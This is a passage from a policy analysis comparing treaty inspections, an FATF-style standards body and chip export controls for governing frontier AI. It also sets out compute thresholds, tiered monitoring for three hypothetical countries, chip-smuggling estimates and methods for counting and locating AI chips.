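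The main penalty is losing access to chip imports. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import state-of-the-art AI chips only if the agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. This is milder than the MIRI team's threat of force, but if the rule were applied literally, Country A would oddly need a certified system for supervising frontier training to replace 16 chips. A sensible agency would give such countries a much simpler certificate. Belfield also wants the agency to promote research and share benefits, which would give Country A another reason to deal with it.

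The first phases now look less secure than in 2024. Under President Trump, the American institute has moved from safety towards national security and competition, according to *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, a commentary in Perfil. Belfield expected his proposed institutions to take years or decades in any case. The IAEA opened in 1957, but the NPT, which gave it most of its inspection work, entered into force only in 1970.

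Belfield defends the nuclear comparison by pointing out that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59. A May 2026 commentary in Fortune rejects the comparison because nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites and tests that others could verify, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that already exists all over the world. The commentary proposes finance as a better model. The nuclear comparison suits frontier training, but finance is a better model for the everyday use and misuse of AI, which, like money laundering, passes through thousands of private companies, too many for any inspectorate to visit.

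### A standards body that assesses governments

Trager (2026), who co-directs the AI Governance Initiative at the Oxford Martin School, developed the financial comparison in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. He sees little hope for now of a binding US–Chinese treaty on the pace of AI development. He proposes a body that would write safety standards, certify the countries that meet them and name those that don't. Members would then trade AI technology only with certified countries. Trager and eleven co-authors proposed a similar scheme in 2023 in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, which also certifies whole jurisdictions rather than companies. Under the 2023 scheme, members would ban imports of goods if any part of the supply chain used AI from an uncertified country.

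His main example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration, not a treaty. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. Assessors from other countries read a government's laws, visit its officials and judge whether the system works in practice, but they don't inspect banks. FATF can put a country with serious failings on its grey list, with a plan of reforms to complete, and it puts the worst cases on its blacklist. In 2025 the blacklisted countries were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

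Most of the punishment comes from private banks. FATF members must make their banks apply extra checks to business with blacklisted countries. A bank that mishandles a risky client may face fines in the billions and lose the partners it needs to make payments in dollars. Trager explains that many banks leave blacklisted countries, and that costs rise even for countries on the grey list. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. For an economy of $20 billion, that would be about $1.5 billion. The effect of the list is difficult to separate from the effect of the problems that put a country on it, but even half that loss would alarm most finance ministers.

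Critics complain that the system is hardest on poor countries, which have fewer officials to carry out the reforms and which foreign banks can leave without losing much profit. In February 2024, 12 of the 21 countries on the grey list were African. The United States has never been on it, although a 2016 review severely criticised its rules on anonymous companies. The FATF partly accepted the complaint in October 2024, when it changed its criteria so that the least developed countries would normally avoid the process that leads to listing unless they posed a significant risk.

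An AI body could copy that exemption from the start. Otherwise the same thing might happen to Country A, whose researchers depend on foreign cloud services and models because they have few chips. A cloud company that earned little there could find it cheaper to close the accounts than to carry out extra checks. Country A would then lose most of its useful AI because its parliament was slow to pass a law on training runs, even though nobody there could attempt the runs it covers.

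Trager's possible standards include a ban on developing models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and compulsory monitoring and safety tests by third parties. Governments would also have to ensure that AI systems develop their successors only under strict supervision and that someone can stop the process. Members would revise the rules quickly after new incidents, as the FATF did when it adopted standards on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Most countries without frontier AI would have to pass these rules and show that officials could apply them.

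Trager argues that, because laws are public, adoption would be easy to verify without inspectors. Enforcement would be harder to verify, since Country C could pass an excellent law and then never check whether its data centres comply, because their foreign clients bring in a lot of money. The FATF had the same problem in finance and now rates the effect of a country's laws separately from their wording. Trager would also use data from the companies that provide computing power to frontier models, and agreements under which leading developers share information directly. With these, the body could notice a large run that Country C had failed to report. It would be much less likely to discover a secret government project on government hardware, where a treaty with inspectors has a clear advantage.

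The penalties depend on who joins. Trager thinks that China and the United States probably would, especially if their trading partners signed first, and that governments could set up the body within months. He notes that chipmakers depend on Dutch machines, German optics, Korean memory, and materials from Japan and Taiwan. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, who suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU could also use their customers as leverage, by together requiring companies to pass safety tests and independent audits before selling in their markets. More than 30 political leaders now support the call for an international AI agency, up from 22 original signatories.

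This could put real pressure on the largest companies. It would have less effect on Countries A, B and C, which don't make their own chips. They need finished chips, cloud services and models, many of which come from American companies, so a body without the United States would find it hard to punish them. They might also resent standards that others had written. Perfil's commentary mentions the precedent of the Global Partnership on AI, whose new members must endorse principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, even if they had no say in drafting them.

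### Control by chip suppliers

The United States already restricts chip exports on its own, without a treaty or a standards body. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Norway and Finland, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, including very poor ones such as Somalia, could expect a refusal. The rule limited every other country, including India, Brazil and Poland, to roughly 50,000 chips through 2027. Companies that met US security standards and governments that signed an agreement with Washington could get more.

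Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer did not count towards the limit. The rule would not have affected Country A, and Country B could have built its whole stock from small orders. Country C would have reached the ceiling. This was a fairly good way to concentrate on the countries with the most hardware. But the tiers reflected alliances and embargoes as much as any danger from AI, and a country in the middle tier couldn't move up just by passing a good safety law.

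The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries in the middle tier. Individual deals replaced the general system. That month, President Trump visited the Gulf and announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates promised to protect American technology from diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those in the Emirates. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, on strict security and reporting conditions.

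The Gulf agreements show that a supplier can quickly get a host country to accept monitoring if it has something the host badly wants. But the conditions US officials announced were mainly about keeping chips away from China and bringing investment to America. They did not require the hosts to test models for dangerous capabilities or to warn other countries about incidents, so a Gulf government could meet every condition and still rent out its chips for work that would worry its neighbours.

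American policy towards China has also shifted. Fortune (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips there for a 25 per cent fee. Less than a year later, the United States introduced the licence requirement for five third countries. It has also restricted foreign access to its most powerful models, according to Perfil. A government planning a data centre that will take years to build has good reason to doubt that today's conditions will still apply when the centre opens.

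### Whether denial makes monitoring unnecessary

Denying a country the chips it needs to train a dangerous model may seem to make monitoring it pointless. Denial requires little of other countries and doesn't need that country's consent. It works well against frontier training as long as hardware is scarce, which is probably why nobody needs to inspect Country A for secret training runs.

But the supplier still has to know where the chips go. A company can order a few thousand, resell them abroad and report them as broken. To catch this, officials must check deliveries, question buyers and sometimes visit data centres, which is a form of monitoring. The supplier's government keeps the results, so Country C's neighbours would learn about a suspicious cluster only if Washington chose to tell them.

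Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed to do the same work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms have historically improved about threefold a year. At that rate, in about three years Country B's 2,000 chips could do what takes Country C's 50,000 today. To keep up, suppliers would have to refuse ever smaller orders, and would soon be turning away hospitals and universities. The MIRI team wants to restrict research on algorithms for this reason, but chip controls cannot do that.

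Denying countries chips also encourages them to look for other suppliers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging chip industry, and a government that America had refused would be an obvious customer. A country denied chips by both powers would have almost no other supplier, but if the two competed for its business, either could sell where the other refused, and the country could use this to bargain for easier conditions.

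Denying a country chips doesn't stop people there from using released models or renting computing power abroad. Supplier controls can reduce the number of places that need inspectors, but they can't replace incident reports, customer checks at cloud providers or a national office that responds to other governments.

The three designs can work together. An assessment of laws and institutions, with the FATF's newer leniency towards the poorest countries, would suit Country A better than inspections. Country C needs inspectors or something close to them, because a law alone would reveal little about 50,000 rented chips. Control over chip supplies could support either approach if suppliers tied it to safety and kept the conditions stable. The table shows what each design would mean on its own.

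| | Country A (16 chips) | Country B (2,000 chips) | Country C (50,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with inspectors | It must pass a law and watch for new clusters, but its present chips need no inspections. If it stays out, it can't easily replace them. | It must register its clusters and get approval for medium-sized training runs. If it leaves, it loses its larger clusters. | It must accept permanent monitoring. A client's secret training run could lead to sanctions or even an attack on a data centre. |
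| Standards body | It needs a short law and a few trained officials. A bad rating could cost it foreign cloud services and models. | It must show that it supervises its main operators. A bad rating would stop it from expanding. | It must share data about large clients. A bad rating would drive them away, but a secret state project might go unnoticed. |
| Control by chip suppliers | It has no duties, and nobody is obliged to warn it about dangers from abroad. | It may need a licence to expand, but it can use its existing chips with little supervision. | It must meet the supplier's conditions to get more chips, and those conditions may change before its next data centre opens. |

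## Setting thresholds and levels of monitoring

A treaty body, a standards body and a chip supplier would all need a threshold below which they don't monitor a country. Without one, inspectors would spend much of their time on places like Country A. The IAEA has had almost 70 years to build up its staff, and in 2025 it made about 3,000 field checks at more than 1,400 nuclear sites and other locations, according to elbalad.news. A new AI body would start with far fewer people. A clear threshold would also let governments know in advance what would trigger an inspection.

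A threshold can limit the total FLOP used in a training run or the number of chips in a cluster, which is a set of connected chips, regardless of what the owner does with them. Each limit is weak without the other, because inspectors can count chips but can't tell from the count what they have computed, and a limit on FLOP is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are.

### MIRI's proposed lines

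Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* would require the government to hand over all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP before a run in the middle range. Post-training, meaning any further training after the main run, would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. These limits would apply alongside the 16-chip threshold for registering clusters.

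MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the thresholds are based on compute. Ideally, a treaty would limit what models can do, but nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Developers can estimate the compute for a training run before they start, and outsiders can check the estimate by monitoring the chips. Using more compute also costs more, so few people would cross a threshold by accident.

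MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute it would take to build superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake hard. It therefore set a ceiling well below the compute used for today's best models, although it doesn't consider those models dangerous in this sense. The ceiling would have ruled out two well-known open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). A training run at the ceiling costs around a million dollars, which most governments could afford.

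The lower limit of 10²² is meant to spare hobbyists. Above it, developers could use only methods that existed before the agreement, and inspectors would probably check the code against an approved list. The agreement could also make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The 16-chip threshold follows from the limits on FLOP. According to the notes on the draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an unregistered cluster could pass the lower limit quite easily but would find the upper one impractical. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so very few private individuals have that many.

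Small clusters are also hard to find. The drafters expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that its 16-chip threshold probably can't be reliably enforced. Such a threshold still has some use because it makes secret clusters illegal and gives whistleblowers something to report, but most of the burden falls on people who obey it. Negotiators have sometimes left out what they couldn't detect, as they did with underground nuclear tests in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The drafters mention that treaty as a parallel for a staged approach, in which governments would register the largest data centres first and smaller ones later.

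Governments that want to supervise frontier development without stopping it have chosen much higher compute thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

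### What the three countries could train

A short formula shows how long a country would need to reach any of these limits if all its chips worked on one run:

days = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

Here 4 × 10¹⁴ is the number of useful operations an H100 performs each second, at 40 per cent of its rated speed, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The last row of the table uses a real frontier model, Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.

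| Size of run | Country A (16 chips) | Country B (2,000 chips) | Country C (50,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (MIRI's limit for monitoring) | about 18 days | about 3.5 hours | about 8 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ban) | about 5 years | about 15 days | about 14 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU's line) | about 50 years | about 5 months | about 6 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | about 2,500 years | about 20 years | about 290 days |

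The choice of threshold affects Country B's treatment more than any other country's. Country B could break MIRI's ban in about two weeks, so anyone who shares MIRI's fears would want inspectors there from the first day. Someone who worries only about models on the scale of Grok 4 would see no threat from it for now.

MIRI's times for 16 chips are about 40 per cent as long as those in the table. MIRI assumes that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and that they run at 50 per cent of their rated speed. MIRI's assumptions and the table's are both reasonable, but an agreement would have to specify one set, or two governments could declare very different capacities for identical hardware.

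A limit on each cluster also leaves a gap, because Country B could put its 2,000 chips in 125 separate rooms of 16 and register none of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and that developers trying to evade a ban would have a reason to do so. Slow connections between 125 rooms would make a run much less efficient, but a patient government might accept the delay. The monitoring body therefore needs to know each country's total number of chips as well as the size of its clusters.

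### How better algorithms lower the line

A limit on FLOP is a substitute for a limit on capability, and the relation between the two changes as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years:

FLOP needed = FLOP needed today ÷ *gᵗ*

Scher and colleagues' threefold yearly gain would cut the compute needed for a training run 27-fold over three years. Country B could then match Grok 4 in about 270 days instead of 20 years, without buying any more chips. With a sixfold yearly gain, the reduction would be 216-fold and the run would take about 34 days. Even at this faster rate, Country A would need more than 11 years.

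The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. At the slow end, the run would still take Country B more than three years after three years of progress. MIRI adds that more recent data suggest a trend much faster than threefold, but gives no number. A cautious planner should allow for a sixfold yearly gain, which is a little above the paper's range.

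Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If a body lowered its limits by the same percentage every year, another such invention could leave them too high. On the other hand, an improvement in an American laboratory doesn't reach Country B automatically, because companies keep some methods secret and engineers need experience to use the published ones well.

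The same arithmetic applies to the limit on cluster size. To give the same protection as 16 chips today, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year of threefold gains and to less than one after three. It would then begin to cover powerful home computers. Most computers outside data centres are too weak to need monitoring now, according to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, but governments will eventually have to change what they count as AI hardware. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor people's home computers even if it were possible. A regime that doesn't restrict research has to revise its limits often and accept that they will eventually stop working.

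### Whether compute measures danger

Some critics think that compute is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker concluded that existing thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. DeepSeek-R1 is an example that supports her argument. MIRI counts it as close to the frontier, yet it took less than a hundredth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4, released six months later.

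Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run by giving it better data, or by letting it work for longer on each question, which uses compute after training has ended. MIRI accepts that researchers don't yet understand well how compute in post-training and in everyday use affects performance. Removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning takes so little compute that no workable limit would catch it. A specialised model may also be dangerous at a much smaller size than a general one. Biden's order allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold.

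How to count training compute is open to dispute. If a developer uses one model to write practice questions for another, officials could count the compute used by the first model as part of the second one's training or leave it out, and the totals might differ a great deal. MIRI agrees that such rules need more work.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler view compute thresholds more favourably in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They would use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but not to decide what precautions a developer must take. This answers much of Hooker's criticism, though the filter would still miss a dangerous model trained with compute below the threshold. Compute would also be a better guide to capability under the halt that MIRI wants, because restrictions on research would keep the link between the two more stable. Belfield's and Trager's regimes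 would allow that research, so they would have to rely more on tests of finished models.

The criticism has less force when chip counts are used to sort countries. Country A's count is enough to establish that nobody there is about to train a rival to Grok 4 on local hardware, even though it can't show whether a model is safe.

### A nuclear precedent for small countries

The IAEA has half a century of experience with a similar problem. States that join the NPT without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the agency's system of reports and inspections, on all their nuclear material. Many of these states have almost no such material, and since the 1970s they have been able to suspend many of their safeguards duties by adding a small quantities protocol to their agreement. To qualify under the original 1974 text, a state had to have no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor and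 only limited amounts elsewhere, such as no more than ten tonnes of natural uranium.

*How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that the original protocol suspended most reporting and all inspections. A government didn't have to send the agency an initial list of its nuclear material, so inspectors couldn't check whether the government qualified. The agency granted the protocol unless it had information that cast doubt on the government's claim.

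The agency first noted the problem in its safeguards report for 2003. In 2005 its 35-member Board of Governors decided that the protocol was too easy to get and suspended too many requirements. The Board kept the protocol but approved a stricter version, which requires a government to submit the first list and preserves the agency's right to inspect. The government must also tell the agency as soon as it decides to build or authorise a nuclear facility, and the protocol then stops applying.

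The Board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one, so each government had to agree to it in an exchange of letters. In April 2022, 26 of the 96 states with an operative protocol still had the old text, which dates from 1974. By 30 June 2025 the new text applied in 86 states and the old one in 13, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Elbalad.news reports that the number with the old text fell to 11 by the end of that year. The agency now refuses to draw any conclusion about whether states that still have the old text use their nuclear material peacefully.

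Most of the delay probably has innocent causes. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia point out that many of these countries are poor, have few or no nuclear activities, and may have no nuclear laws or regulator. At the end of 2021, a quarter of all states with an operative protocol had not named anyone for the agency to contact about safeguards. An AI body would have the same difficulty in Country A, where the first useful step might be to find an official who will respond to it.

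Saudi Arabia was a more serious case. It kept the original protocol while it built a small research reactor near Riyadh and planned nuclear power stations. The 1974 text required notice only six months before nuclear material entered a facility, so a government could build almost an entire reactor before inspections began. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol in the year to June 2025. Myanmar also had the original protocol in 2010, when a defector from its army claimed that the army was trying to develop nuclear weapons. The agency therefore had no right to inspect, and outside experts could only argue over the defector's photographs.

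An AI agreement could avoid these mistakes if every country, however small, declared its chips at the start and accepted a visit when there was a specific doubt. The body should also be able to update the rules for all members at once, because twenty years of exchanging letters would be far too slow when the compute needed for a task may fall by two-thirds in a single year. When the lighter rules end matters even more for AI than for reactors, because reactors take years to build, while xAI says it turned an old factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days.

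### Three levels of monitoring

The IAEA also varies its effort among countries with more nuclear activity. Its staff estimate how long a state would need to acquire material for a weapon by each possible route and sort the routes into three bands: up to two years, two to five years, and more than five. The IAEA checks the shorter routes more often and more intensively. It describes this as a way to "differentiate between States without discrimination", because the same method applies to every state.

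An AI body could similarly set thresholds by how long a country's chips would need for a reference training run, such as one the size of Grok 4's. A country needs about 20,000 H100-equivalents to finish that run within two years, the IAEA's shortest band, so the highest level of monitoring could start there. The middle level could cover countries that might soon be able to do the same through better algorithms alone. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, about 730 chips would be enough for a two-year run starting three years from now, so the middle level could start at 700. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would have to start closer to 90.

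| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the country | fewer than 700 | 700 to 20,000 | more than 20,000 |
| Example | Country A | Country B | Country C |
| Duties | The government declares its chips once, reports large purchases and names an official whom the body can contact. | It also registers clusters of more than 100 chips, updates the list every year and gives notice of runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. | It updates the register every three months, and operators report their largest customers and training runs. |
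| Inspections | Inspectors come only if there is a specific doubt. | Inspectors visit a few sites each year. | Inspectors monitor the largest sites continuously and visit others regularly. |

These numbers depend on the reference run. If negotiators used MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP instead, the highest level would begin at about 40 chips, and Country B would be in it. A sensible reference would be the smallest run that has produced a model with an agreed dangerous capability, such as the ability to help substantially with a biological weapon. Testers would have to identify that model, and governments would probably argue about the result.

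The thresholds would also have to change over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Country B would enter Level 3 in just over two years with the chips it has now, and Country A would enter Level 2 in about three and a half. Moving them to higher levels would be absurd if models like Grok 4 had turned out to do little harm. By then people would have used such models for years, so the body would have much better evidence about the danger. Each annual review should therefore consider evidence of harm as well as progress in algorithms, and the body could raise the thresholds if defences had improved.

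Apart from a review, four events should move a country up:

- The government approves a data centre that would take the national total over the next line. The change should happen on approval, before construction starts.
- Buyers in the country order enough chips to cross the line, even if they plan to spread them over many small sites.
- Someone gives notice of a run above 10²⁵ FLOP in a Level 2 country. Only the site concerned needs Level 3 monitoring, and only until the run ends.
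- Inspectors find a large undeclared cluster, or the government refuses a visit. The higher level should last until the government has explained the discrepancy and inspectors have checked the explanation.

If Country B approved a data centre for 25,000 chips, for example, it would move to Level 3 that day. While the site was still empty, inspectors could agree with the builders on where to put cameras and meters. If the project were abandoned, Country B would return to Level 2 as soon as inspectors confirmed that the chips had never arrived.

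## Counting AI chips and finding undeclared ones

The monitoring levels depend on how many AI chips a country has, and at first the only figure would be the government's own. A monitoring body could check that figure by first comparing chip makers' sales records with import records. The government would then set up a national register, and inspectors would confirm that the chips were where their owners had declared them. The body would search for undeclared chips only after these steps.

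| Step | Access it needs | Whether it works today | Help a poor country would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' records | Sales data from chip makers and the companies that build servers | Partly, because companies know their direct customers but can lose track after a resale | Very little, if the body collects the data and passes on the country's share |
| Import records | Customs data from the country and its trading partners | Partly, because customs codes rarely separate AI servers from ordinary ones | Training for customs officers and someone to compare the records |
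| National register | A law that makes owners declare their chips | Yes | A model law and a ready-made database |
| Check of declared chips | Entry to server rooms | Yes with inspectors, but remote checks can't yet withstand a determined government | Visiting inspectors, perhaps from a team that serves a whole region |
| Search for undeclared chips | Satellite images, electricity data, informants and a right to visit suspected sites | Only for very large sites | Analysts for the images and quick expert help to answer a false alarm |

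### How many chips go astray

Diversion means that chips reach a buyer or country that the exporting government has not approved. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips equal to about 660,000 H100s into China, in breach of US export rules. This would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 13 times what Country C has. The 90 per cent interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter is detected.

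Earlier estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with this one's. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model, so the overlap is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

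Public allegations of chip diversion alone add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for most of them. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion, although the indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have gone to China. Still, 50,000 chips are enough to move a country from the lowest monitoring level to the highest.

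Many smaller cases also involve countries without frontier AI. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Governments along such routes may face tighter export rules because of this trade even if they know nothing about it, so they have their own reasons to want a reliable count of chips.

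### From the factory to a national register

AI chips are easiest to count where they are made. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. The notes to the draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It suggest monitoring the production of fast memory and processors, and every later stage up to server assembly. The factories also make phone chips, but inspectors could tell the two apart because AI chips have far more fast memory and special circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers.

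*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describes a precedent for monitoring what leaves a factory. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Chips are much easier to hide in a truck than missiles are, so inspectors at a chip factory would also need its production records.

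Nvidia's records would not be enough either. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, which Epoch AI counts as equivalent to 2 million H100s. Chinese manufacturers would also have to take part, or the count would be too low in any country that buys from them.

Import records can show where chips go after the first sale, and a large mismatch between two countries' records of the same trade is worth investigating. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It doesn't prove smuggling, because customs offices often disagree about where goods came from, and not every server contains AI chips.

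*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for imports that far exceed what a country's declared data centres need. This would be simple in Country A, where a single large delivery would stand out, and harder in Country C, which receives new hardware all the time. Outsiders can already do a rough version of this check for governments that lack the staff. For example, in October 2026 Epoch AI published a tool that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of the world's AI computing power.

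A national register would list each chip's type, serial number, owner and location, and owners would report every sale, move or scrapping. Scher and Thiergart think a register could be running within a year. The main difficulty is the millions of chips already in use, which nobody has tracked centrally. But old chips soon make up a small part of total computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued, a worldwide register of new chips alone would cover about 60 per cent of all AI computing power after one year and 84 per cent after two. It would cover much less of the computing power in Country A, because the country may well buy its chips second-hand.

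The authority can then compare the register with the trade records, much as an accountant checks a warehouse:

expected chips = last year's chips + imports + domestic production − exports − scrapped chips

Suppose Country B had 1,500 chips a year ago and has since imported 650, exported 100, scrapped 50 and made none. It should now have 2,000. If the owners declare 2,000, the accounts balance, but they would also balance if an owner had secretly sold some chips and still declared them.

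Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, acknowledge that an enemy could use a list of sites to choose military targets, but reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Country B, however, can't retaliate as those two governments could, and it would have even more reason to worry under a treaty that allowed strikes on data centres. The monitoring body should therefore keep the addresses to itself and give other governments only national totals.

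### Checking a random sample

Suppose 40 of Country B's 2,000 declared chips are missing. Inspectors don't need to look at all of them. If they pick 100 serial numbers at random, the chance that every one of those chips is present is:

(1,960 ÷ 2,000) × (1,959 ÷ 1,999) × … × (1,861 ÷ 1,901) ≈ 0.13

They would therefore find at least one gap about 87 per cent of the time. With 143 checks, the chance rises to 95 per cent.

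For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the share of chips missing. If 2 per cent are missing, this gives 150 checks, slightly more than the exact number. For a given share, the total number of chips in the country hardly matters. If 1,000 of Country C's 50,000 chips were missing, also 2 per cent, inspectors would need about 148 checks. If only 40 were missing, they would need about 3,600. In countries with many chips, sampling is therefore good at finding large losses but poor at finding small ones. In Country A, an official could film all 16 serial numbers instead of sampling.

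How inspectors choose the chips also matters. AI chips usually sit eight to a server, so 100 randomly chosen chips would be spread over about 84 of Country B's 250 servers. Opening 13 servers and checking every chip inside would be quicker, but it would find a gap only 24 per cent of the time if the 40 missing chips had been removed as five complete servers. Inspectors should also keep their selection secret until they arrive, and make sure nobody moves chips between sites during the visit.

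A missing chip doesn't prove diversion, because it may be at a repair shop or someone may have filed a form late. If Country B can produce the repair receipt, inspectors should close the matter. If several chips in the sample are missing without explanation, inspectors should count every chip at that site. Sampling from the register cannot detect chips that were never registered.

Baker and colleagues would extend random checks to cover chips from manufacture to destruction, possibly exempting people who own only a few. Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and seals so that chips stay in place between visits. All of this is possible with present technology. The obstacle is political, since governments and companies would have to let foreign inspectors into their server rooms.

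### Checking location from a distance

Software could make some of these visits unnecessary. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Servers in several places can narrow down the position. The result is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from northern China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

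The chip must also prove its identity with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected secure location checks to take two to four years to develop. They also described a faster option, a tamper-proof case with its own small processor that technicians could fit around existing chips. It might take one to two years to design and another year to produce and install. In 2026 MIRI wrote that the method still needed better protection against tampering.

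Baker and colleagues give reasons for caution about hardware security in general. In 2020, for instance, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had been certified as highly secure. Location software may therefore be enough to catch a company that resells chips against its government's wishes, but it offers much less assurance if the government itself is hiding them.

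The United States is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act passed a House committee in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The act would also require chip makers to share credible information about diversion with the US Commerce Department. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on the final bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

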